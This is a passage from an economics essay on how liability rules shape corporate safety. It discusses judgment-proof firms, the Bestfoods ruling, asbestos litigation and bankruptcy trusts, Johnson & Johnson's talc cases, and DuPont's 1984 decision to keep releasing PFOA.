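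The owners of the storage company could do the same. If the company has $12 million, strict liability leads it to buy the precaution, and its yearly cost for care and expected damages is $90,000. Suppose its owners then have it borrow $10 million against its property and pay the cash out to them. If an accident happens, the lender takes the first $10 million and the victims get the remaining $2 million. The company therefore drops the precaution, and its yearly cost falls to $20,000.

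Secured debt does not always make a company less careful, though. In Che and Spier's numerical example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which will also bring in $200 in cash. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and effort that costs the entrepreneur the equivalent of $18 would reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. If the medallion secures the loan, the lender runs no risk and charges no interest. The entrepreneur then has $200 to lose, so the effort saves him $20 on average and he makes it. If the law put victims ahead of the lender, the lender would ask for $333 back to cover its risk. The entrepreneur would then have only $167 to lose, so the effort would save him only $16.70 on average and he would not make it.

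But he can also borrow against the $200 and spend the money, which leaves him with nothing to lose and no reason to be careful. Che and Spier therefore propose limiting how much lenders can collect before victims do. In the example, the limit would be the price of the medallion, and lenders would collect anything they were owed above that only after the victims had been paid.

van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, collected similar stories from oil shipping, where the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 exposed companies to much larger claims over spills. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so take on the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Companies with only one ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Since most of that period came before the Act, the Act can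 explain only part of the rise.

Competition can push owners to keep too little money to pay their victims, even if they would rather keep enough. At the storage site, a company that can pay in full bears $90,000 a year, while a rival with $2 million bears $20,000 and can charge its customers less. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that liability can therefore fill an industry with small companies that could not pay for a serious accident. Large companies fill it instead if they are sufficiently better at preventing accidents.

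Beard argued in 1990 that companies close to bankruptcy may be too careful, because if an accident would take everything a company has, money already spent on safety is money the victims can't take. This saving is tiny when accidents are rare. At the storage site, it reduces the effective price of the $50,000 precaution by $200. Van ’t Veld and colleagues add that self-interested owners would not leave spare cash in such a company anyway, because they could pay it to themselves as dividends.

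### What companies did when liability changed

The best-known study of whether companies behave like this is Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. American employers' potential liability for diseases caused by work rose sharply in the early 1970s. Such diseases appear so late that a small company may have closed before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins measured each industry's hazard by how often its workers came into contact with known or suspected carcinogens, and compared this with the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. Small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a markedly higher rate. Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies passing risky work to small ones.

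The pattern has other possible explanations. Small companies might have entered because they could undercut rivals with more to lose, as in van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, even if no large company handed work over to them. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that higher liability can bring in new firms even if every firm can pay in full, because it can reduce the size at which a firm produces most cheaply, leaving room for more firms. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, gives more direct evidence of outsourcing. It found that companies facing claims over hazardous materials became less likely to carry out every stage of production themselves. However, Brooks (2002) found that the oil industry had become more integrated overall as liability grew.

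The evidence from state pollution laws is also mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental releases of toxic chemicals across American states as they adopted strict liability. The releases became less frequent and less severe, so liability had some of the intended effect. Small firms may have come to specialise in the riskier processes, though the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

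Large companies can also put dangerous work in subsidiaries that they still own. Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 American businesses belonging to the 67 largest US chemical groups, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. Among groups headquartered in states with strict environmental rules, heavily polluting sites were more likely to be several layers of ownership below the parent. There was almost no such pattern in states with weak rules. This is consistent with parents avoiding liability, but it is only a correlation.

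Much better evidence comes from a 1998 ruling that changed who pays when a subsidiary cannot. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. This liability comes from a statute rather than tort law, but it too arises after the harm. An average cleanup costs $43 million, enough to bankrupt many subsidiaries. Before the ruling, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay as an operator of its subsidiary's site. Some courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while others required that it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

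The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), leaving a parent liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Parents in the first group of regions therefore gained protection that parents in the second group mostly already had. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure the effect on pollution between 1994 and 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and they allowed for differences between parents and between chemicals.

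Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their ground pollution by about 5% to 9% relative to the other plants. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. The effects were concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as the theory predicts. Output and employment did not measurably change. The results therefore support the prediction about care but not the one about activity, perhaps because much of the cost of preventing ground pollution doesn't depend on how much a plant produces.

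These effects are modest. Plants reported changes to their processes in only about 5% of cases to begin with, so the fall was less than one percentage point. But the ruling removed only part of the threat, because the subsidiaries remained liable and regulators still controlled how they disposed of waste. The companies reported the pollution figures themselves, although the penalties for false reports give them some reason to be accurate. The study leaves little doubt that some parent companies allowed more pollution once they no longer had to pay for it.

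The theory helps predict who will neglect safety, and the Bestfoods evidence is consistent with it. Limited liability is harder to justify for parent companies than for ordinary shareholders. It lets people invest in many companies without supervising each one, but a parent is usually well placed to supervise its subsidiary.

### Losses beyond bankruptcy

All these calculations depend on the size of the company's assets relative to the loss. In the rare version of the storage accident, the loss is $10 billion and the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000. Strict liability induces the company to buy the precaution only if it has at least about $8.3 billion in assets, and negligence only if it has at least $5 billion. Under strict liability, a company with $2 million would reduce its expected liability by $12 a year if it bought the precaution.

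Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs the company nothing more. This can make the more dangerous of two designs look safer. Suppose a company with $10 million is choosing between two such designs under strict liability.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $200,000 | $1 million |
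| Expected damages per year | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Design B causes five times as much expected harm, but the company expects to pay a tenth as much for it. If the designs cost the same to build, the company chooses B. Liability has encouraged it to risk a rarer, far worse accident instead of a moderately bad one. The company also wouldn't pay anything for an emergency plan that limited the loss under design B to $100 million, because a loss of that size would still bankrupt it.

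In the most extreme case, a catastrophe destroys the courts or kills everyone who might sue. The company's expected damages are then zero, however rich it is. Higher damages or a bigger insurance policy would not help, because both depend on someone winning a judgment.

The people running the company would presumably die as well, which gives them a reason to be careful apart from the law, but that reason is small compared with what is at stake. Suppose ten managers each value their own life at $10 million, and the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. Their combined expected loss is $1,000 a year. A precaution that removed three fifths of the risk would be worth $600 a year to them, so they would not spend $50,000 on it for their own sake. At the same value per life, the expected loss to eight billion people is $800 billion a year.

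The prospect of damages can still reduce such a risk indirectly if the same carelessness also causes smaller accidents. A company might install better valves to avoid lawsuits over smaller leaks, and those valves might also prevent a leak that would kill everyone. But a precaution that is useful only against the final catastrophe would not save the company any damages.

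## What did asbestos litigation show about harms that appear decades later?

Even a company that could pay in full may take too little care if the harm appears long after the conduct that caused it. Suppose the accident at the storage site is a leak into the groundwater, and the neighbours fall ill thirty years later. A company that earns 8% a year on its money would have to set aside only about $1 million today to pay the $10 million in damages. The precaution still lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%, but it now saves the company about $6,000 a year instead of $60,000. It costs $50,000, so the company does not take it.

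If society also discounts future harm at 8%, the company is right not to spend $50,000 on the precaution, because it would prevent only $6,000 of harm in today's money. The company takes too little care when it discounts future harm more steeply than society does.

| Discount rate | Value today of $10 million due in 30 years | Yearly value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $60,000 |
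| 3% | $4.1 million | $24,700 |
| 8% | $1 million | $6,000 |
| 15% | $151,000 | $900 |

Governments often use discount rates of around 3% to assess public projects, while companies usually expect a higher return. At 3%, the $50,000 precaution is still not worth taking. An equally effective one costing $20,000 would be, but a company that discounts at 8% would take neither. Some economists and philosophers think nobody should discount future illness and death at all, which would make even the $50,000 precaution worth taking.

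Delay also makes it less likely that anyone will collect. Let T be the number of years before the harm appears, r the company's discount rate, s the chance that the company still exists and can pay, and q the chance that the victims sue and win. The precaution then saves the company

(p₀ − p₁) · q · s · L / (1 + r)^T

a year. Its value to society has the same form, but without q and s, and with society's discount rate in place of r. If the company has a 2% chance of closing in any year, s is about 55% after thirty years. If only half of the victims could still prove their case by then, the $6,000 falls to about $1,600.

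A manager who decides against a precaution will probably have retired by the time anyone sues. In principle, the share price could make her careful, because it would fall as soon as investors learned of the hazard. But the company is often the first to learn of a slow-acting hazard, and it has good reason to keep quiet about it or to avoid investigating it closely.

### Deadlines for suing

A statute of limitations gives a claimant a fixed period in which to sue, often two or three years for a personal injury. If the period began with the exposure, a worker whose disease took decades to develop would lose his claim long before he had symptoms. Most American states therefore apply a discovery rule to asbestos disease, so the period begins when the worker discovers the injury, according to *Asbestos Litigation*, a 2005 monograph from the American research organisation RAND. In California, the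 period begins only when the disease stops him doing his ordinary job.

The discovery rule can push people into suing too early. A chest X-ray may reveal scarring on the lining of the lungs in someone who feels well, and in most states that discovery starts the time limit for suing. The law traditionally allows only one suit for each wrong, however many injuries follow. A worker with scarring therefore had to sue while he was healthy or lose the right to, and once he had sued, he could not sue again if he developed cancer. Many states now allow a second suit for cancer. Some courts also keep a register where a healthy claimant can file a suit that stays inactive until he falls ill.

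These rules are probably one reason so many asbestos claimants were not seriously ill. In the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims each year were for conditions other than cancer, and RAND found some evidence that most of those claimants were not yet impaired. RAND attributed the rise in claims mainly to growing awareness of the disease and to lawyers' advertising.

A statute of repose is harsher because its cut-off runs from the sale of a product or the completion of a building, whether or not anyone has fallen ill by then. If the cut-off is ten years and the disease takes thirty, the seller's expected damages are zero. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive keeps a general ten-year cut-off and extends it to 25 years for latent injuries, which is still too short for many asbestos cancers. Repose has real advantages, because old evidence is unreliable and companies and their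 insurers need to know at some point that they can no longer be sued. But it gives the most protection to sellers whose products take longest to cause harm.

### One disease, many companies

Someone who sues before the deadline still has to prove who made him ill. Suppose an insulation worker breathed equal amounts of asbestos dust from twenty companies' products and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The disease is so closely linked to asbestos that there is little doubt about the cause. But each company supplied only 5% of the dust, and he cannot show that he would have stayed well if any one of them had supplied none. If courts required that proof, all twenty would escape liability.

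Courts have mostly let claimants win without proving whose asbestos caused their disease. Many American courts ask whether a company's product was a substantial factor in the disease, judging by how often, how regularly and how closely the claimant worked with it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), Britain's highest court held that an employer could be liable for a worker's mesothelioma if it had materially increased the worker's risk of the disease.

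Courts must then decide how to divide the damages. Suppose the worker's damages are $2 million and fifteen of the twenty companies have gone bankrupt and pay nothing. If each company owes only an equal share, the remaining five pay $100,000 each and the worker gets $500,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $2 million from any of them, so the five end up paying $400,000 each. Each surviving company then pays four times the harm it did, and that amount depends on how many other companies have failed. This matters for deterrence because a company cannot reduce the extra $300,000 by being careful.

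### What the industry knew, and when

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre that twentieth-century manufacturers put into insulation, roofing, floor tiles and brake linings. Estimates of the number of Americans exposed to it range from 27 million to 100 million. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) that by 1900 asbestos was a recognised cause of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that can be fatal, and that by 1960 researchers had established its link with mesothelioma.

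Some manufacturers knew early that asbestos was dangerous. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better off they would be. His letters came to light in the 1970s, during the litigation. According to RAND, the dangers were known long before the Second World War, yet many manufacturers failed to warn their workers or protect them adequately.

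Asbestos manufacturers suffered their first important defeat in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), when a federal court became the first appeals court to uphold a judgment against them for failing to warn a worker. Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, and he died before his case came to trial. The court held the manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their own products. Since nobody could tell which exposures had made Borel ill, it held them jointly liable. American consumption of asbestos peaked in 1973.

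Borel won 38 years after Simpson's letter, so the threat of liability evidently did little to protect the people who worked with asbestos during those years. Discounting would help explain this. The trust that pays Johns-Manville's victims puts the usual delay before symptoms at about forty years, and at an annual discount rate of 8%, a dollar due in forty years is worth less than five cents today.

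But companies faced little threat of liability at the time. Workers' compensation laws generally barred employees from suing their employers, and strict liability for defective products spread through American courts only in the 1960s. To be deterred, a manufacturer in 1940 would have had to foresee the law of 1973 as well as the disease. Asbestos is therefore a poor test of how companies respond to delayed liability that they expect. It does show that when a harm takes decades to appear, the relevant liability rules may take just as long to develop, which leaves companies little chance to respond to them beforehand.

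### The bankruptcies and the trusts

Claims multiplied after *Borel*. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had made asbestos claims, and defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion. RAND estimated that $21 billion of this went on defendants' legal and other costs and $19 billion on claimants' costs, leaving claimants about $30 billion, or 42%. Legal and other costs therefore came to about $1.33 for each dollar claimants kept. In 2007 the American Academy of Actuaries cited estimates that the final cost of American asbestos exposure would be between $200 billion and $265 billion.

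Johns-Manville was the leading defendant until 1982, when it filed for bankruptcy as the Manville Corporation. The filing halted the suits against it, and claimants turned to other companies. Many of those companies later went bankrupt too: 19 filed in the 1980s, 17 in the 1990s and 36 between 2000 and mid-2004. By 2011, GAO had counted about a hundred bankruptcies at least partly due to asbestos.

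These bankruptcies had to deal with people who had inhaled the dust but were not yet ill. If a company paid everyone who was already sick and then closed, those who fell ill later would get nothing. The solution was a trust, which takes over the company's asbestos liabilities and some of its assets and pays claims for decades. The first opened in 1988, and in 1994 Congress wrote the arrangement into section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code. All present and future asbestos claims against the company must go to the trust, and the company stays in business without them. At least 75% of current claimants must approve the plan, and a separate representative represents those who have yet to fall ill.

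From 1988 to 2010 the trusts paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, or roughly $5,300 per claim on average. Each trust sets a value for each disease but pays only a percentage of it, so that money remains for later claimants. GAO found percentages ranging from 1.1% to 100%. The median was 25%, according to RAND (2010), a study that asbestos defendants and insurers helped to fund.

Victims can usually claim from several trusts and also sue solvent companies, so they may recover far more than 25% of their losses in total. RAND knew of no research that compared victims' total compensation with their losses. The trusts do show how far the original companies fell short. Those companies had exposed their workers to harm that they could not fully pay for when the claims came due, which is the judgment-proof problem delayed by several decades.

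The trusts also have to decide claims when evidence has been lost. A claimant may be able to prove from government records that he worked for a company known to have used asbestos, but not that he handled a particular product. GAO notes that accurate work records may no longer exist after so long, in which case a trust may have to rely on other people's testimony or its own professional judgment.

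As the original manufacturers failed, claimants looked for others to sue. The first wave of suits involved about 300 companies, according to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*. By 2002 claimants had named at least 8,400, across 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification. RAND warned that making minor contributors pay large sums undermines deterrence. If executives believe that what a company pays has little to do with what it did, they have no reason to change their behavior.

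Much of the cost fell on people who had no part in the companies' decisions about asbestos. RAND cites an estimate by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues that asbestos bankruptcies had destroyed between 52,000 and 60,000 jobs by September 2002. Workers at the bankrupt companies who had retirement savings plans lost about a quarter of the plans' value on average. Most of the executives who had decided against warning labels in the 1940s had retired or died by then.

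### Did liability come too late?

Liability came too late to protect most of the victims of asbestos, though later awards could still compensate them. In 1982 Nicholson and colleagues projected that exposure to asbestos between 1940 and 1979 would cause about 229,000 cancer deaths among Americans between 1985 and 2009. Another projection was closer to 40,000. RAND found that the higher projection's figures for mesothelioma were very close to the recorded cases. Whichever projection is right for the other cancers, most of those years of exposure came before *Borel* and all of them came before the Manville bankruptcy.

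There is a better case that liability later helped to drive asbestos out of use. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a thousand tonnes a year by the late 2010s, although no general ban was in force. The Environmental Protection Agency issued one in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of it in 1991, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. Insurers began to exclude asbestos from ordinary liability policies in the mid-1980s, so a company that kept selling it after that would have had to pay any new claims itself.

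Regulation was also tightening, however. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and limits on asbestos dust in workplaces followed. The Environmental Protection Agency banned particular uses, such as sprayed insulation, and substitutes improved. News coverage of the disease would have put customers off even if nobody had sued. All of this happened over the same years as the lawsuits, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the fall in asbestos consumption the lawsuits caused. But consumption almost disappeared without a general ban, so it is hard to believe they had little effect.

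The fall in asbestos use probably saved many lives. New cases of mesothelioma in the United States peaked at about 2,500 a year in the early 2000s, roughly thirty years after asbestos consumption peaked, and GAO reports that experts think the epidemic is receding. So liability may well have protected people who started work in the 1980s, though it did almost nothing to protect their parents' generation. That protection depended on earlier victims falling ill and suing while asbestos was still on sale, since lawsuits could not have deterred sales that had already ended.

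It is much less clear whether the litigation made other industries more careful. Executives who followed it would have learned that a product whose harms take decades to appear can destroy a large company. But they could also have learned to keep fewer records of what their company knew, or to leave dangerous work to small companies with few assets to lose, as Ringleb and Wiggins's study of hazardous industries suggests some large companies did. They might also have concluded that the worst of the liability would come long after they had left.

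### Solvent companies in bankruptcy

Unlike ordinary litigation, bankruptcy lets a company reach a single settlement that binds people who have not yet fallen ill. Some companies that could easily pay their debts have tried to get such a settlement without going bankrupt themselves, using a manoeuvre called the Texas two-step. The company first uses a Texas statute to split in two. One of the new companies takes the business and most of the assets, while the other takes the lawsuits and a promise of funding. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which halts the suits against it, and the bankruptcy court can extend the halt to the healthy business.

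Georgia-Pacific, a large maker of paper and building products, did this with its asbestos claims in 2017, and the suits were still on hold in 2025. People with mesothelioma usually die within a year or two of diagnosis, so almost everyone who was ill when the delay began would have died by then.

Johnson & Johnson tried the same approach with its talc-based baby powder. Tens of thousands of women have sued. Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026) describes their allegation that the powder contained asbestos and gave them ovarian cancer. The company says its talc is safe and never contained asbestos. In 2021 it moved its talc liabilities into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy within days.

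A federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of that case in 2023. Johnson & Johnson had promised the subsidiary up to about $61.5 billion, and the court held that a subsidiary with that much funding was not in financial distress. A second filing failed later that year. Johnson & Johnson made a third attempt through a subsidiary called Red River Talc, offering about $8 billion, and said that 83% of current claimants supported the plan (Johnson & Johnson, 2024). A bankruptcy judge in Texas rejected it in March 2025. The company then reversed about $7 billion it had reserved for the plan and went back to fighting the suits in court (Johnson & Johnson, 2025).

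The three bankruptcies paused the litigation for more than three years, though they did not free the company from the claims. At a discount rate of 8%, delaying a $5.5 billion payment by three years reduces its present value by more than $1 billion, before legal costs. The delay between exposure and disease already lowers the present value of the payments a company expects, and a pause it can count on lowers it further.

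On 27 July 2026 Johnson & Johnson announced a settlement of about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims for an estimated $5.5 billion, or roughly $72,000 a claim before lawyers' fees. The deal takes effect only if at least 95% of the claimants join. The company would pay up to $3 billion in 2027 and nothing more until 2028. The total is not capped, and Chris Seeger, a lawyer who helped negotiate the deal for the claimants, said it could reach $7 billion or more (Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026)).

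The ovarian cancer claimants settled from a weak position because they had trouble proving causation. Five days before the settlement was announced, the federal judge overseeing most of the cases had ordered them to show why he should not dismiss their claims. Johnson & Johnson (2026) reports that, in two test cases, they had withdrawn their expert witnesses on whether talc caused the particular woman's cancer. Ovarian cancer has several causes, and the cause of a given case is often unknown, so a study might show that talc raises the rate of the disease without showing that it made any particular woman ill. By contrast, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the company had earlier settled about 95% of the mesothelioma suits over its talc.

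Deterrence is likely to be strongest for the few latent diseases whose cause can be identified from the diagnosis alone. For the rest, a company may expect to pay nothing or a great deal, depending on which experts the judge allows to testify. One jury awarded billions of dollars to 22 women who blamed Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder for their ovarian cancer, but the company says it won 16 of the 17 ovarian cancer cases tried in the eleven years to 2025.

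It is uncertain whether talc causes ovarian cancer, so there may have been no harm to deter. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified talc as probably carcinogenic in 2024, but the company says decades of research support its safety. The company stopped selling the talc version of the powder in the United States and Canada in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, and describes this as a commercial decision. If talc does cause ovarian cancer, the lawsuits may have helped end its sale, but only after generations of use. If it does not, the company has lost billions of dollars to lawsuits over a harmless product.

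The 2026 settlement covers only existing claims. Women who used the powder years ago and fall ill later can still sue, whereas the Red River plan would have settled their claims in advance.

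## Did the threat of liability restrain the makers of PFAS?

Asbestos manufacturers in the 1940s had little reason to expect that workers would ever win large sums from them. By the 1980s, chemical companies had seen workers do so, and some were making products that could do similarly slow harm, including PFAS. PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of about 12,000 man-made chemicals that resist heat, oil and water. Manufacturers put them in non-stick pans, stain-proof fabrics and firefighting foam. They hardly break down in nature, so they are called "forever chemicals", and researchers have linked some of them to cancer, liver damage and thyroid disease.

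The best-documented case concerns PFOA, or C8, which DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. Lawsuits forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these documents in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to work out what DuPont's executives knew and what each of their options was worth to the company.

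### What DuPont knew in 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical persisted in the environment and built up in the human body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to prove that PFOA was the cause, but under DuPont's own guidelines a defect rate of 20% was alarming. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or nearby residents what it had found.

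In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area, and tests found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled its production.

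DuPont's case is a better test than asbestos of how a company responds to delayed liability. Johns-Manville had filed for bankruptcy less than two years earlier, so any large manufacturer could see what a latent disease might cost. DuPont was also rich enough to pay for the harm.

How much the executives understood is less certain. The memo of the meeting records "a consensus" that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of chronic exposure. Shapira and Zingales object that the memo left out key findings, and they fault DuPont for not investigating further. But they found no clear evidence that senior managers knowingly chose to harm anyone. They also quote an internal description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue", which they date to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. That makes it weak evidence of what the executives expected in 1984, and the legal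 department's wish to stop is stronger evidence.

### What the choice was worth to DuPont

Shapira and Zingales assume that the executives cared only about profit and ask whether cutting emissions would have paid. DuPont's staff estimated in 1984 that an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At a discount rate of 5.6% after inflation, the total in 1984 money is

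$1 million + $1 million / 0.056 ≈ $19 million.

The estimate of the harm covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. It includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer, about one of testicular cancer and 140 of thyroid disease each year. The total harm for 1984 to 2013 comes to $369 million, with each lost life valued at $3.6 million in 1984 money.

Shapira and Zingales call this figure ultraconservative, and it does leave out environmental damage and harm to people who lived further away. But the kidney cancer estimate assumes that the risk doubled for all 70,000 people, although some were exposed to much less than others. Their conclusion would still hold if the figure were much too high, because the incinerator was worth buying even if it prevented only about 5% of the estimated harm.

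Giving up PFOA altogether would have cost far more. Managers thought it would put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk, which Shapira and Zingales convert to about $1.1 billion in 1984 money. On these figures, the best outcome for society was for DuPont to keep making Teflon and buy the incinerator.

DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion over PFOA. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, those payments were worth only about $100 million to someone deciding in 1984. The table shows an approximate calculation of this figure, assuming that all the money for the health study and medical monitoring was due in 2005.

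| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water class action | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| Federal penalty for withholding information | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 3,500 injury claims | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

So even if DuPont had been certain to pay these sums, it would have borne only about a quarter of the estimated harm. That would still have justified a $19 million incinerator. But the company was not certain to pay. Let B be what it saves by not cutting emissions, π the chance that someone catches it, L the legal bill and R the business it loses through a damaged reputation. Polluting is then profitable if

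B > π(L + R).

If R is zero, polluting pays whenever π is below 19/100, or 19%. If DuPont had also expected to lose $100 million of business, the threshold would have been about half that.

The threshold depends heavily on interest rates. Shapira and Zingales use the rate on three-month Treasury bills. They note that the ten-year rate, arguably a better match for such distant payments, was 13.5% at the time of the meeting. They also cost the incinerator as if it would run for ever, although DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013.

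| Assumptions | Incinerator | Legal bill | Polluting pays if π is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and Zingales's own | $19 million | $100 million | 19% |
| Incinerator runs only until 2013 | $15 million | $100 million | 15% |
| Until 2013, interest at 13.5% | $11 million | $43 million | 25% |
| Until 2013, interest at 4% and inflation at 2% | $23 million | $390 million | 6% |

At the lower interest rates of recent decades, the same lawsuits would have been a much stronger deterrent. However, all four rows rest on the assumption that the incinerator would have saved DuPont all of its legal costs, though it could not have undone the plant's previous 33 years of PFOA releases. If it had saved only half of those costs, the 19% threshold would have been 38%.

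### How likely was DuPont to be caught?

Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance well below 19%. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had not disclosed. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, so companies had evidently been withholding a great deal and mostly getting away with it.

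Shapira and Zingales also point to four strokes of luck. First, the Tennants, the farming family who brought the first suit after their cattle drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill and died, found Robert Bilott through a family connection. Bilott was a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and could spot a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. Second, DuPont's lawyers had written candid emails without realising that claimants could obtain them. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to recover the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, Bilott's team spent $70 million of settlement money on a health study instead of sharing it out. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if each of these events had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

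That calculation understates the risk DuPont faced. The health study mainly increased the amount DuPont owed, and it would have owed something without the study. The secret could also have come out in other ways, for example if an employee had gone to the press or another family had found another lawyer. If there were just four independent routes to a successful suit, each with a 6.25% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 23%, which is above the threshold. Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, or whether they thought about it in those terms at all.

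The effect of delay is better supported. If the same payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth about $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below about 7%. If they had come twenty years sooner, the threshold would have been about 3%.

### Why secrecy paid

In the simple model of liability, the chance of a suit is fixed, but DuPont could lower it. An in-house lawyer held workshops for employees on what not to write down about PFOA. When the company's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994, recipients of a memo about the chemical had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

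Higher damages would make this kind of concealment more worthwhile. If concealment reduces the chance of a $100 million bill from 20% to 10%, it saves the company $10 million on average. If the bill were $300 million, it would save $30 million. So the threat of liability, which is meant to make companies more careful, may instead lead them to hide what they know, especially when victims cannot discover the cause of their illness for themselves.

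DuPont was more careful with its workers than with the plant's neighbours, and the workers' exposure would have been easier to trace to the plant. By 1984 it had set strict limits on their exposure, and the executives heard at the May meeting that the plant was meeting them. The memo of that meeting contains no discussion of what level was safe for the neighbours.

Regulators depended on DuPont for information too. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could not restrict or require tests of chemicals already on the market without evidence of a substantial risk. Most of that evidence was in the manufacturers' files, and DuPont reported on PFOA under several names. DuPont had set its own safety limit for the community at 1 part per billion. After the Tennants raised the alarm, a team that DuPont and the regulator jointly appointed raised the limit to 150. The state official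 who had signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting company that DuPont hired to carry it out. The EPA penalised DuPont $16.5 million in 2005, which was less than the incinerator would have cost.

The executives also had little reason to fear for their reputations. By 2003, when the national press took up the story, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the coverage and found that it hardly ever named the people involved in the decision. The main exception was the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop.

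### What the companies have paid

Bilott's team funded a health study and offered local residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions. About 65,000 took part, making it one of the largest studies of its kind. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked PFOA to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

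About 3,500 people with these conditions had claims against DuPont. The first trials led to awards of $1.6 million to $12.5 million, and in 2017 the company settled all the claims for $670.7 million, an average of about $190,000 each. The evidence these claimants needed to show causation came from research paid for with money from an earlier lawsuit. The women who blamed talc for their ovarian cancer had no comparable evidence.

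In 2015, just before it lost the first of those trials, DuPont moved the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours. A spin-off can leave victims with a poorer defendant, but the judge warned that this one would not necessarily protect DuPont. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the litigation was the main reason for the spin-off. In 2019 Chemours sued, alleging that DuPont had badly underestimated the liabilities it was passing on. In 2021 Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, another company that came out of DuPont, agreed to share future PFAS costs. The spin-off allowed DuPont to refer journalists' questions to Chemours, but it did not free DuPont of the liability.

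The largest settlements concern 3M, whose firefighting foam contaminated groundwater near airports and military bases. In 2023 it agreed to pay public water suppliers up to $12.5 billion over 13 years, according to Claims Journal's *3M Commits Nearly $7.4 Billion to Settle PFAS-Related Claims* (2026). It settled with New Jersey in 2025 for $450 million over 25 years. The combined PFAS settlements of DuPont, Chemours and Corteva total more than $1 billion, according to Boone's *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion* (2026).

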